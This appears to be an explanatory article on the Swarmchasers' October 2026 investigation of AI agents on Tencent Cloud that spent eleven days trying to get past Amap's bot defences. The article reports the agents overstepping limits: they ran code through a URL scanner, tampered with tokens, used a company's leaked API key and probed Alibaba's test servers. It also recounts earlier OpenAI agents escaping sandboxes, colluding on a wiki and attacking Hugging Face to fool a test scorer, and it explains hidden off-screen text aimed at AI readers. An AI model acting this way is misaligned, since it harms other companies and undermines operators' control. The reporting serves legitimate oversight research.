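# How researchers used hidden text and a fake mailbox to talk to rogue AI agents (October 2026)

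## The case in outline and its background

In October 2026 the Swarmchasers, a group of volunteer researchers, exchanged messages with AI agents running on the cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web reader or a code runner. These agents had to answer everyday questions about places in China, such as which entrance of a zoo most people navigate to. They looked for the answers on Amap, the map service of Tencent's competitor Alibaba. Amap tries to block automated visitors, and the agents tried one way after another to get past its defences. The Swarmchasers published a web report about the agents' activity while it was still going on. When they saw signs that agents had read the report, they added text that people viewing the page could not see. It offered the agents a service that would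 get data from the web for them. The service was only a mailbox, which the researchers ran together with an agent built on Claude, the language model of the American company Anthropic. Several agents wrote to it. In the group's full report, *We found a Chinese fleet*, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no earlier case in which an outside party communicated with a running fleet of rogue agents.

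### The sequence of events

The agents' trail begins at 20:57 UTC on 28 September 2026, when a first batch of 20 scans of Amap pages, all about the Summer Palace in Beijing, appeared on urlquery.net, a public security service that opens web addresses for its users. In their preliminary report, *We found a Chinese agent fleet*, Perez, Elasky and colleagues (2026) counted 144 scans on 30 September, 67 on 1 October, none on 2 October and four on 3 October. On 4 October there were 1,810 scans, covering 213 places. Usually four to eight runs (a run is one agent working on one question) were active at once that day, with a peak of 14.

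The Swarmchasers discovered the activity over that weekend, 3 and 4 October, and published the preliminary report online that Sunday, at a hackathon, while the agents were still active. At 03:33 UTC on 5 October, someone outside the group posted a note in one of the agents' drop boxes, the temporary web inboxes where they collected their results. The writer cited the report and told the agents' operator to change its infrastructure. Scans stopped at 04:11 and resumed at 12:00. Perez and colleagues found little evidence linking the note to the pause. After the pause, the agents kept using the same inbox until it reached its limit of 50 requests, and created new ones only then.

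Some time after publication, the researchers found another kind of message in a drop box that seemed to confirm that agents knew about the report. Newtalk's *中國人工智慧加入「失控」大軍 騰訊AI被指越界操作* (2026), a Taiwanese news story, adds that the agents had apparently begun to use the word "fleet", the researchers' own name for them. Neither sign is conclusive. The outsider's note had shown that strangers could also write to these inboxes, so a message there need not come from an agent. Still, the signs were enough for the Swarmchasers to try to make contact by adding the hidden text to the preliminary report.

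The order of events in Eicher and colleagues' account implies that the hidden text went up after the drop-box message, so after 4 October, and before the evening of 7 October, when the researchers and an agent were already writing to each other. About ten messages from agents arrived the day after the text went up, according to Newtalk. The exchange that opens the full report begins at 22:21 UTC on 7 October, when the researchers asked which model they were talking to. The agent replied in just under seven minutes.

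The recorded activity ends on 8 October, after eleven days. Eicher and colleagues report more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from Amap. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), gives the group's count as 2,818 and notes that most attempts failed or returned login screens, blank results or pages meant to stop bots.

The full report followed on 14 October, and technology outlets including Decrypt covered it the next day. On 16 October Tencent's AI unit, Tencent Hunyuan, wrote on X that the activity came from an evaluation of third-party models, that some agents had shown browsing behaviour it had not intended, and that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. Reuters reported that this appeared to be the first time a major Chinese company had acknowledged an incident with rogue agents. Alibaba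 declined to comment.

### Agents, sandboxes, fetch tools and scanners

A simple chatbot answers a question from what its model has learned. An agent works in a loop: the model reads the task, chooses a tool, reads what the tool returns and decides on the next step, until it has an answer or runs out of time. If a map page won't load, the model reads that result like any other and may well try something else without being told to. This persistence makes agents useful and also explains how a question about zoo gates could turn into eleven days of attempts on another company's website.

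Agents run code that no person has checked beforehand, so operators usually confine them to a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses they can reach. A sandbox seldom cuts an agent off completely. An agent with a research task has to read the web, and it commonly does so through a fetch tool, which downloads the page at a given address and passes it to the model as text. This text doesn't show how the page looks, and the Swarmchasers' hidden text depended on that, because a sentence that is invisible on a human reader's screen can reach the model just as a large headline does.

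Many modern sites, especially maps, assemble their content with small programs that run in the visitor's browser. A fetch tool that only downloads text may never run these programs, but a URL scanner does. People built URL scanners for security work. Someone submits a suspicious link, the scanner opens it in a browser on its own machines, and the service publishes a record of what the page did. An agent in a sandbox can use the same service as a complete browser on someone else's computer. Сизов (2026) explains in *Дослідники в США відстежують китайський «флот агентів» зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, that agents often use urlquery.net to load sites they cannot reach directly. Because the scanner publishes its records, each visit leaves a trace that anyone can read.

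### A fleet and not a swarm

"Swarm" and "fleet" both describe many agents running at once. Agents in a swarm communicate to share findings, divide the work and adjust to one another. Agents in a fleet work on similar tasks without communicating, and if they act alike, it is because they have similar goals and presumably the same design. Eicher and colleagues chose "fleet" for the agents on Tencent's cloud because they found no evidence that these agents coordinated in real time.

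The choice rests on what Perez and colleagues observed. They saw no agent reading another's inbox, no common channel and no moment when many runs changed their method together. They did find that some programs agents had written for one place turned up again in scans for another, in each case after the program's source had become public on urlquery.net. Such copying could let one run benefit from another's work without any messages between them, which falls short of both coordination and full independence. Because the researchers worked from public traces, they may also have missed contacts that Tencent's internal logs would show, although Tencent's own review found none.

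According to The Straits Times, the Swarmchasers call an agent "rogue" if it takes actions outside its intended scope or completes a task in an unintended way. The term does not imply that the agent has escaped from anyone or follows a plan of its own.

### The incidents that made people look

The distinction between fleets and swarms came out of two incidents earlier in the year, both involving agents of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. In July 2026 some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of those that went astray had received impossible tasks because of an error. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, and between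 8 and 13 July roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives this account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at the safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and could read over a thousand transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They relied heavily on AI agents to get through the material, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reported that one of these agents had taken part in the hack.

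The other incident took place on public websites. On 4 September Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. It documents about 18,000 posts by agents, most of them on DSEwiki, a German-language wiki that had seen 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. They had timed research tasks and were allowed to read the web but not write to it. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the restriction seems to have relied on page-view requests being unable to change a page, but the old wiki software let them do so. From 24 May the agents used the wiki to share links, then answers to tests, then ways around their sandbox. They gave themselves 3,700 names, according to Ars Technica's article *OpenAI agents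 discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. Von Arx and her co-authors think this was a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

The wiki case made it seem possible for outsiders to investigate such incidents without a company's help. Investigating the Hugging Face attack had required OpenAI's cooperation and its internal records. The wiki posts had been on a public website for more than two months when the four authors described them, and anyone with patience and a search method could find such things. OpenAI had not disclosed the posts, even though visitors from addresses linked to the company had been looking at the wiki since 21 June. This gave some reason to think that companies would not always report such things unprompted.

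### The Swarmchasers

Within hours of the wiki report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, was sharing other sites where agents had posted. He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search other sites for the odd names the agents chose for themselves and the phrases they kept reusing. Wiedermann-Möller belonged to a server called Swarmchasers on the chat platform Discord. By 10 September its members believed they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds were only a handful of posts. Nobody had independently confirmed much of this, and for most of the sites the volunteers could not tell who was running the agents.

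The group already existed when some of its members met at the October hackathon, an event on agent swarms where small teams worked quickly on projects. Eight people signed the preliminary report from the hackathon. They included Ethan Elasky, who heads the company Palaestra Research, Jonathan Elsworth Eicher of Antimemetic AI, Alecto Irene Perez and Rowan Howard-Jones; one author is listed only as ConcurrentSquared. Seven of the eight later wrote the full report, and Eicher, Elasky and Howard-Jones led the project. They had no official role and, unlike the METR and Redwood investigators, no access to the operator's transcripts.

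They had a good idea of where to look. The research lab Transluce had already published findings about agent activity on the scanner urlquery.net, and traffic through it had exposed OpenAI's agents before. Сизов notes that agents there were often not very hard to find because they tended to repeat the same methods and made almost no effort to hide. The activity the Swarmchasers found in the scanner's records in early October looked familiar in that respect, but the pages were Chinese, the agents' code appeared to run on Tencent's cloud, and the agents were still active.

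## What the agents were doing, and whether they were rogue

The Swarmchasers never saw the agents' instructions, so they had to infer the task from the programs the agents wrote. According to DoNews' *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了*, a column on a Chinese technology site, they concluded that the agents were trying to find out which entrance most Amap users go to when navigating to a given place, and what share of users go there. Each run covered one place. For Chengdu Zoo, the answer was the north gate with 71%, ahead of the east gate with 23% and the southeast gate with 6%, according to FintecDaily's *腾讯云被曝出现智能体越界事件，偷偷爬了高德11天* (2026), a reposted Chinese article. Other runs covered Chengdu's panda base, Tongren Hospital, the botanical garden in Wuhan or the Qinghai provincial museum. The task seems to have varied, since one agent later told the researchers that it was checking how many entrances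 Amap labels at a scenic spot.

### Why anyone would ask an AI about zoo gates

A person can answer the question in seconds, because Amap prints the percentages on the zoo's page. They show which entrance users' navigation ended at, so only Amap has the data. *为了查“公园哪个门人最多”，一批腾讯AI智能体，在高德上折腾了11天* (钛媒体 [TMTPost], 2026) points out that this makes the question close to ideal for testing how well a model can browse the web. It has one right answer, a number, so it is easy to grade. A model is unlikely to remember the figure from its training, and a search engine won't help much, so it has to read the figure from Amap's page or the interface behind it. In *专访研究团队还原“失控智能体”访问高德3.5万次背后*, an interview for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, Elasky told 岳 (2026) that he took the task for a routine test of search ability.

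The agents' behavior would make little sense if the aim were to steal Amap's data, which is the obvious alternative explanation. The data does have commercial value, because Amap ranks businesses by how many users actually navigate to them and has begun to package place data as a product for AI agents. But the agents covered only 216 places by 钛媒体's count, one per run, and returned to the same places repeatedly. On the busiest day, 4 October, they made about eight and a half scans per place. Some programs accepted a stored copy of the page up to 30 days old, which is good enough for matching an answer key but not for selling fresh data.

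The question is hard to cheat on because the answer is only on Amap's site, but this also makes it risky to give to an agent, because Amap tries to keep automated visitors out. An agent that took Amap's refusal as final would have had to report that it couldn't find the figure, and a grader looking for a percentage would presumably have marked that wrong.

### How Amap kept the agents out

According to DoNews, Amap has three layers of defence. It checks for a session cookie, a small record that earlier pages leave in the browser, and for a token, a code that a program on the page computes on the spot. If the visitor still looks automated, Amap shows a captcha, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software.

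All of this depends on an ordinary browser, which the agents didn't have. Their tools could request Amap's page but couldn't do what it required of a visitor, so the agents got a login screen, a captcha or an empty page. In each run, the agent then had to find the number another way or give up.

### What they tried instead

钛媒体 sorts the agents' methods into five kinds, in order of how far they overstepped.

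In the mildest case, the agents wrote small programs and got the scanner urlquery.net to run them in its browser. Eicher and colleagues describe this as using the scanner to run code remotely. According to Elasky, the agents did this because a request from a real browser looks as if a person made it.

The agents also went through intermediaries. Some public services return the text of a web page, and translation services fetch a page to translate it. Amap receives these requests from the intermediary's servers, and if the service already has a stored copy, it may not need to contact Amap. People use such services every day, and this alone would hardly have alarmed anyone.

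The agents moved from avoiding Amap's defences to tampering with its anti-bot tokens. The researchers decoded 426 of the agents' programs. About 190 referred to Alibaba's anti-bot library, and 182 to the security tokens, according to 观察者网's *腾讯云上的智能体，被曝“越狱”2600余次探测高德地图* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha. Some of these programs tried to capture tokens the page had produced, and others tried to produce their own. Amap rejected the homemade tokens, and the researchers found no evidence that any of the tampering worked. The two counts are not counts of attacks, because a program can refer to a library just to check whether it has loaded, and many programs probably appear in both.

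Seven scan reports contained credentials for Amap's programming interface, which lets other companies' software request map data. Each company identifies itself with a key, and Amap counts its requests against a quota. The agents found keys in code that people had left on the public web. Three requests about one place, Lizhi Park, used three sets of credentials. One was a key that Amap publishes for use in web pages, and its quota had run out. Another came from a 2022 tutorial, and Amap refused it. The third was a key and security code that a company had leaked in its own public code, and the agent used them to get the park's details, photographs and entrance locations. Antipov (2026) adds in *ИИ-агенты Tencent начали искать входы в зоопарки, а закончили чужими API-ключами* that some of the other keys failed because they worked only for particular web domains. The researchers could not find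 out who paid for the successful requests. They also don't know whether the agents' instructions allowed them to use keys they came across.

In another 57 scan reports, agents tried the addresses of Alibaba's development and pre-production servers, which are used to test software before its release. These attempts involved 30 places and four servers. One address led to a range of addresses that Alibaba uses internally. Some of the servers' addresses could be found by searching the public web, so an agent could have learned them without breaking in anywhere. There is no record of a useful reply from any of the four servers.

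### How often it worked

As far as the public traces show, the agents hardly ever obtained the entrance shares. 钛媒体 counts only five runs that did, or roughly one for every forty places. Of the records the researchers captured, 45% ended at the frame of an Amap page with no data in it.

Perez and colleagues name four of the five places: Chengdu Zoo, Beijing Wildlife Park (26% for the main gate), World Park in Beijing (41% for the east gate, the highest there), and the Shanghai Museum. The fifth is probably the Global Center, a huge building in Chengdu, for which FintecDaily gives 40% for the ground-level car park. The Shanghai Museum result is the least certain of the five because that run had no tag or drop box linking it to the others, so Perez and colleagues inferred that it belonged to the fleet.

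All five answers came through a third-party service that turned the Amap page into text. Eicher and colleagues write that the agents sometimes bypassed the anti-bot protections, which seems to contradict the finding that no tampering worked, unless "bypassing" means going through an intermediary. The leaked company key did return real data, but as far as the accounts describe it, that data was details and locations, not the percentages. So none of the answers the agents are known to have found came from their most questionable methods.

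The true success rate may have been higher than one in forty. An agent that got its answer with its ordinary tools had no reason to use a scanner, and one that asked a page-reading service directly would have left no record on urlquery.net. The recorded runs are probably those in which easier methods had already failed.

### Why the totals differ

Press accounts give very different numbers for the same activity, mainly because they count different things.

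The basic unit is the scan, one submission of an address to urlquery.net. The researchers had 2,048 scans of Amap pages by the end of 4 October, a lower bound because some records had expired. 岳's news story of 15 October reports that they had 2,599 scans involving Amap's domains by 5 October. Eicher and colleagues' "more than 2,600 attempts" covers the whole period to 8 October. The 2,818 in The Straits Times is less clear, but the simplest reading is that it is the same kind of count continued through the last day.

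The figure of 35,300, also a minimum up to 5 October, is the number of network requests. When a browser opens a map page, it separately fetches images, programs, pieces of the map and data, and each fetch is a request. The first 20 scans of the Summer Palace produced about 1,800 requests to Amap, according to Perez and colleagues' table. The average over the whole period was between 13 and 14 requests per scan. In the introduction to the interview, 岳 calls the 35,300 requests "attempts" to obtain data, which makes the activity look more than ten times as large as it does in the researchers' summary.

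None of these figures measures the number of agents. An agent that failed usually tried again, so a single agent could account for many scans. The number of places is therefore a better guide to the number of tasks.

### Is "rogue" the right word?

The Swarmchasers call these agents rogue, and two of the project's leaders explained to 岳 what they meant. Howard-Jones said it depends on whether the agents got around the limits of their sandbox, did things their operator would probably not have approved, and went beyond their task. He argued that an operator who wanted agents to run programs in a remote browser could have given them one. Elasky put more weight on particular acts. The agents searched public code unrelated to their task for leaked keys, used the keys at least once to obtain data they had no right to, and probed the entrances to Alibaba's internal servers. He said the researchers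 had found no sign that anyone had told the agents to do any of this.

An unnamed person with knowledge of the matter gave the newspaper a very different account and said the agents had behaved normally. The person said they had only looked for every possible way to complete their task and had not tried to attack or hack anything.

This reply is partly right. There is no evidence that the agents broke out of their sandbox or broke into someone else's system, both of which OpenAI's agents had done in the Hugging Face attack in July. The agents' traffic left Tencent's sandbox through a proxy that the operator had set up for it, and 观察者网 notes that the researchers found no evidence of entry into Amap's internal systems. Early coverage of the Tencent case was mild. On 7 October, a week before the full report, Сизов wrote that the agents seemed to have done nothing more insidious than get around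 the rules for Alibaba's programming interface.

It is much harder to accept that the agents didn't try. Someone who opens a door with a stranger's key hasn't broken the lock, but few people would say they had done nothing improper. The same goes for forging tokens that exist to keep automated visitors out. These attempts mostly failed, and the insider's description is accurate only if "hacking" means a successful intrusion or something close to one. The description is also hard to reconcile with the company's public statement a day later, which called the browsing "unintended", as Amir quotes it in *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* (2026). Unintended behaviour can be harmless, but if the operator didn't intend it, "normal" describes how such agents usually behave more than what they were supposed to do.

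Howard-Jones's argument about the missing browser also has a weakness. An operator may leave out a tool because it is expensive or because nobody thought of it, and an agent that finds a substitute has then not defied anyone. The researchers can't tell a prohibition from an oversight without the agents' instructions, which they don't have. They also lack the agents' reasoning and internal logs. It isn't known whether the instructions contained any rules about protected sites or about credentials the agents might find. On this point, calling the agents rogue requires guessing what the operator wanted, though the guess is fairly safe for the leaked company key, since few companies would knowingly let a test run on another firm's account.

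By the Swarmchasers' own criteria, "rogue" is a good description of the agents that used the leaked key or probed the pre-production servers, but a poor one of an agent that only asked a translation service for a page. Scans with credentials or pre-production addresses make up between 2% and 3% of the total, though agents tried the pre-production servers for 30 of the 216 places, about one in seven. That is too many to attribute to a single odd run, but most of the fleet has nothing worse on record than borrowed browsers, intermediaries and failed attempts on the tokens.

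The agents could have done all of this while wanting only the answer, and the researchers' use of "rogue" doesn't imply that they wanted anything more. 钛媒体 compares the affair to an unsupervised exam, which fits the agents' conduct. They tried one method after another to get the same percentage, and nothing in the record suggests that they collected keys for later use or sought access for its own sake.

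Some researchers would drop the word "rogue" for this reason. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, which covered incidents from earlier in the year. The main one was a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. In ten of its 122 runs, agents acted outside the test's intended scope. In one of these, an agent invented online identities and pressured a real software developer to approve malicious code. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell said. She thinks calling an AI rogue can hide the human decisions that made the incident possible. She sees the behaviour as a form of an old problem, in which a system meets its stated goal through a shortcut that violates its designers' intent.

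Her objection only partly applies to the agents on Tencent's cloud. As far as is known, nobody asked them to hack. They were working on a question about a zoo, and some of them ended up with another company's credentials. If agents turn to such methods on a task that harmless, the wording of the task can't be the whole explanation. Their behaviour is closer to what worries Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. He told Scientific American that agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen unauthorised methods when these looked useful, and that this seemed hard to train away.

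But Mitchell is right that the word directs attention to the agents and away from the people who deployed them. Someone chose a question whose answer lay behind a competitor's defences, gave it to agents without a browser, and let them run for days. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the earlier incidents had a lack of monitoring in common. It is unclear whether Tencent was watching its agents in October. They carried on for several days after the preliminary report appeared, but the Swarmchasers had not warned the company before publishing it, and no one outside Tencent knows when the company found out.

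## How the agents were found and traced to Tencent

The Swarmchasers found the agents by counting how often websites were submitted to the scanner urlquery.net. According to FintecDaily, they had gone to the October hackathon to build tools for analysing the Hugging Face attack. One of them already had software for processing the scanner's public records. That evening the team ranked websites by number of submissions, and Amap was the most scanned site of 4 October.

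People mostly use a security scanner to check links they distrust, so a national map service is an odd site to find at the top. Amap had also barely appeared there before. Perez and colleagues found one scan of an Amap place on 25 August and no more until 28 September, so 1,810 scans in one day could hardly be ordinary use.

Howard-Jones told 岳 that a team member noticed the activity on 3 October, but the scanner's records contain only four Amap scans for that day. Time zones probably explain the discrepancy, because the records use UTC, and the evening of 3 October in America was already 4 October in UTC.

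TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *Researchers Are Tracking a Chinese AI 'Agent Fleet'* (2026), reports that many researchers have been watching the internet for rogue agents since the Hugging Face attack. A count like this one takes little work, but it only reveals a fleet large enough to change the ranking. The agents on Tencent's cloud had been using the scanner for almost a week, and nobody seems to have reported them until they became its biggest users.

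### Agents or a scraper

The count showed that someone was very interested in Amap, but it could also have come from an ordinary scraper, a program that collects web pages in bulk by repeating the same steps for each one. Elasky told 岳 that the team had ruled this out by the end of its first day, mainly because the traffic was so varied. The code was different on every run, and when Amap blocked one method, the next attempt used another.

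The researchers could compare the code because the agents submitted it to the scanner inside web addresses, which the scanner publishes. The column *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了* (2026), by 字母AI on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, describes the procedure. An agent wrote a small web page containing a program and encoded the page as a long string of characters. It put the string into an address at httpbin.org, a public site for testing web software, which turns such strings back into pages. Then it submitted the address to the scanner, urlquery.net, whose browser opened the page and ran the program. The address contained the whole program, so the Swarmchasers only had to decode the string to read it.

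The visitors' methods kept changing within simultaneous runs, and the busiest hour involved 51 places. People who build scrapers also change their code after a failure, and can do it quickly with an AI assistant, but they would probably not rewrite programs at that rate to find out about park gates. The visitors also kept trying to get the same figure after a failure, whereas a scraper would normally move on to the next page.

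The agents had probably tried the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, before they turned to the scanner. At 18:37 UTC on 28 September, more than two hours before the first batch of scans, someone began saving Amap pages there. Perez and colleagues found that these pages were about the same places as the fleet's first scans.

This evidence doesn't rule out that a person connected a language model to a scraper and let the model rewrite the code after each failure, but such a system would effectively be an agent.

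### The drop boxes

The agents went through the scanner, so Amap received requests from the scanner's browser and not from the agents' own internet addresses. To find out where the agents were running, the researchers had to trace where the results went.

Many of the agents' programs ran in the scanner's browser and sent their findings back to the agents that wrote them through inboxes at webhook.site. This service records when someone creates an inbox, and the software and internet address they use. On 4 October, Elasky traced these records to Tencent Cloud, the part of Tencent that rents out computing power.

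Perez and colleagues first reported that 14 of the 15 Amap drop boxes they could read had been created from Tencent Cloud. In the full report, the count up to 5 October is 17 out of 17, all created from servers in Hong Kong. The two counts are inconsistent unless the researchers reclassified the one exception or could no longer inspect it, but either is a very strong pattern. The five inboxes that the agents created on 5 and 6 October, after the preliminary report had publicly linked the fleet to Tencent, also came from Tencent Cloud.

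The drop boxes prove that software working with the agents was running on Tencent's servers, or at least sending its traffic through them, but not that Tencent was running the software, since anyone can rent a server from a cloud company. The evidence also covers only part of the fleet. Eicher and colleagues found that some runs returned their results through page titles or web addresses, and those runs may have left no drop box to inspect.

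### A proxy called hysandbox-ats

Sometimes the agents' code contacted a drop box directly instead of going through the scanner. According to FintecDaily, every such request had a line ending in "(hysandbox-ats)". Proxies, which forward traffic between a closed network and the internet, add a line like this to identify themselves. "ats" stands for Apache Traffic Server, a widely used proxy program, and whoever sets up the program can choose the name that appears in the line.

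The label suggests that the agents shared one environment rather than belonging to many unrelated customers renting from Tencent. The label alone doesn't show who owned that environment, because anyone can give a proxy any name.

A certificate connects the name "hysandbox" to Tencent. Websites use certificates to prove their identity to browsers, and issuers are supposed to give one only to someone who controls the domain. On 18 August, about six weeks before the first scans, Tencent obtained a certificate covering every address under hysandbox.tencent-cloud.com, which is part of its own domain.

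The certificate doesn't show what ran at those addresses, and it has no direct connection to Amap. Its link to the agents is the name "hysandbox", which two unrelated systems are unlikely to share, particularly when both are associated with Tencent. Someone could have copied the name to incriminate the company, but they would have had little reason to do that for questions about zoos.

It is easier to imagine hysandbox as a product. Cloud companies often put the services they sell under their own domains, and a customer renting a ready-made sandbox from Tencent would leave the same traces, so FintecDaily was right to warn its readers on 15 October that the evidence did not confirm that Tencent was operating the agents.

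One finding makes an outside customer somewhat less likely. Two drop boxes from 30 September, also created from Tencent Cloud, had received requests with the same proxy label for a task unrelated to maps. 字母AI reports that the task involved a website with cancer statistics, and that agents worked on different tasks from the same sandbox on at least six days. This mix of tasks would fit a team testing how well models can find things on the web better than a company that wanted Amap's data, though the team could still have belonged to one of Tencent's customers.

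The researchers also tried to work out which part of Tencent was involved. The preliminary report described the fleet as "likely from Tencent Hy", using the brand prefix of the company's Hunyuan models. In the full report, Eicher and colleagues wrote only that the sandbox was consistent with Hunyuan's infrastructure. That wording was better supported, because a sandbox's name may indicate which team built it, but another team can use it.

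In the interview with 岳, Elasky said, as further support, that the agents themselves knew they were on Tencent's servers. One agent told the researchers that it was running in "Tencent hysandbox". This is weak confirmation. The agents had apparently found the mailbox through the preliminary report, which gives both names in a heading, so the agent may have read them there rather than learned them from its own environment.

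### The agents' dates

The agents attached short tags to many of their scans, and some tags included the date. Perez and colleagues noticed that tags from late in the UTC day already had the next day's date, which is consistent with China's time zone, eight hours ahead of UTC.

This is the weakest clue. Singapore, Taiwan and the Philippines are in the same time zone, and a clock in Japan or Korea, one hour ahead, would produce almost the same dates, so the full report refers only to an East Asian time zone. The date also depends on how the machine's clock is set, or on the date in the agent's instructions. A server in Hong Kong might well use local time whoever rents it, so the tags add little to what the drop boxes had already shown.

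OpenAI was also an obvious candidate, because its agents had used the same scanner earlier in the year. But on 25 September, three days before the first batch of Amap scans, the company disclosed that it had paused tool use by its most capable models. This is slight evidence that the agents were not OpenAI's, though the pause as described would not have covered its weaker models. The drop boxes in Hong Kong are much stronger evidence that the agents came from elsewhere.

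### The account of a person close to Tencent

The Swarmchasers published their preliminary report on 4 October without first telling Tencent, although security researchers often give a company time to respond before going public. They published it during a hackathon, within about a day of noticing the traffic, when they could show where the agents were running but not who was in charge of them. Tencent therefore had no chance before publication to correct the suggestion that its Hunyuan team was responsible.

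They later sent the company a list of questions but had received no official answer when the full report came out on 14 October. They did have an account from an unnamed person close to Tencent, which 岳 described in a news story on 15 October. According to this person, the agents belonged to an evaluation team's temporary research project, which had ended. The team mainly wanted to test how well third-party AI models could browse the web and answer questions. The person said that the models were not Hunyuan's and that the evaluation team was separate from the team that develops Hunyuan. The person also said that an internal review had found no evidence that the agents had worked together against a particular platform or broken into outside systems.

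This would explain why the questions had short, checkable answers, why the same sandbox handled unrelated tasks, and why a sandbox with Hunyuan's prefix could contain other companies' models. AI developers routinely compare their models with those of competitors, so 字母AI's further speculation that Tencent was really testing the sandbox is unnecessary. 字母AI based it on the idea that Tencent had no need to evaluate models that weren't its own.

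An anonymous source close to the company has an interest in making the affair look minor, and outsiders can't check the internal review. Someone familiar with the matter confirmed the account to 岳's newspaper, but that person was also anonymous and may have been the same source. It is also unclear why the project ended. FintecDaily writes that Tencent stopped it after the exposure, while other accounts say only that it had finished. If FintecDaily is right, Tencent took the incident seriously enough to stop the work, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agents had behaved normally.

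### Tencent's public statement

Tencent made its first known public comment on 16 October, two days after the full report and twelve days after the preliminary one. The comment was a short post on X, which 字母AI quotes at length in Chinese. Tencent conceded that some agents had done unintended browsing during its evaluations of third-party models, but denied any deliberate targeting or coordination. It also denied that the activity came from Hunyuan, and promised to control network access more strictly and monitor agents more closely.

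The Chinese news portal ifeng's *腾讯云声明* (2026) attributes the statement to Tencent Cloud and reports that the incident was an accident. The sentences it quotes match those in the post on X, so this was probably the same statement. But the post used "unintended" to describe how some agents browsed, which is a narrower claim than calling the whole incident an accident. Tencent's evaluators presumably did intend to send agents to look for the entrance figures.

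The statement also comes close to settling whether Tencent ran the agents or only rented out the servers they used. The quoted text doesn't name the team that carried out the evaluations. But a company that had only rented out servers would have had strong reason to point to its customer, and Tencent instead reviewed the agents' conduct, described it as unintended and promised to monitor agents better. The Straits Times and Amir both understood this as an admission about Tencent's own tests. The technical evidence alone left Tencent's role less certain, but the statement and the insider's account together make it very likely that Tencent ran the agents.

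Tencent's statement left out much of what the researchers reported, including the leaked company key and the attempts on Alibaba's pre-production servers. Tencent did not name the models or their developers, and Elasky told 岳 that the researchers still couldn't identify them. The promise to tighten network access implies that the sandbox had let the agents reach more than it should have, but Tencent gave no details or date for the changes.

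Alibaba, whose servers the agents had been probing, declined to comment to Reuters, and neither the company nor Amap replied to 岳's newspaper. Neither Tencent nor Alibaba seems to have issued a statement after 16 October, and Amir was still quoting the one from that date on 20 October.

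## The hidden text: a message for software that people could not see

Two days after the Swarmchasers published their preliminary report, they found a new message in one of the agents' drop boxes. It contained a code comment, a note that the computer skips when it runs a program. 钛媒体 reports that the comment used the word "fleet". That was the researchers' own name for the agents, so they suspected that agents were reading the report.

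The researchers could not establish who had written the comment. The agents' programs contained the addresses of the drop boxes they reported to, and urlquery.net published the programs, so anyone who looked through the scanner's records could write to these boxes. An outsider had already used one to leave a note for the operator on 5 October, and Perez and colleagues had described the note in an update to their report. A reader who wanted to imitate the outsider, or to fool the researchers, would have found both the idea of writing to the boxes and the word "fleet" in the report. The word is also fairly common among engineers, who use it for any large group of machines or programs that one operator runs, so a language model could choose it without having read anything by the Swarmchasers.

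Still, these agents were quite likely to come across the Swarmchasers' report. By 6 October it gave some of the figures they were looking for, the entrance shares for several of the places they were working on. Hardly any page outside Amap would have contained such figures, so an agent that searched the web for one might well have found the report.

The researchers got better evidence only after they added the hidden text, when requests for Amap's entrance data began to arrive at the mailbox. As far as anyone has reported, they advertised the mailbox only in that text.

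Accounts of the timing differ slightly. 字母AI dates both the hidden text and the first message to 7 October, while 钛媒体 writes that the first request came late on the third night. That fits if the nights are counted from the publication of the report. They can't be counted from when the hidden text went up, because that was on about 6 October and an agent was already answering questions on the evening of 7 October.

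### One page, two readers

A web page is a file that mixes text with formatting instructions. A browser follows the instructions to draw the page, while a fetch tool usually discards most of them and passes the text to the model. The page's author can therefore hide a sentence from people and still have it reach the model. For example, the author can format the sentence so that the browser draws it beyond the edge of the window or in the same colour as the background.

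A page with the following two lines would work this way:

```html
<p>The museum opens at nine.</p>
<p style="position: absolute; left: -9999px">Free maps are at the front desk.</p>
```

A person who opens the page sees only "The museum opens at nine." The browser draws the second sentence, "Free maps are at the front desk," thousands of pixels to the left of the window, where the person can't scroll. A simple fetch tool removes everything in angle brackets, so the model receives both sentences with nothing to indicate that one was hidden.

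The Swarmchasers hid a line of text by positioning it off the screen, according to 字母AI's column. FintecDaily adds that the text was white.

Eicher and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that only agents using a fetch tool would see the text. Anyone can view a page's code in an ordinary browser. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, also work from the code, and web designers often place text off the screen so that blind visitors will hear it. The text would also have reached any AI assistant whose user asked it to summarise the report, even one with no connection to Tencent.

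But some agents would have missed the hidden text. Certain tools try to extract only the main article from a page and may drop a stray line. Others give the model a picture of the page, which doesn't show off-screen text.

### An offer, not an order

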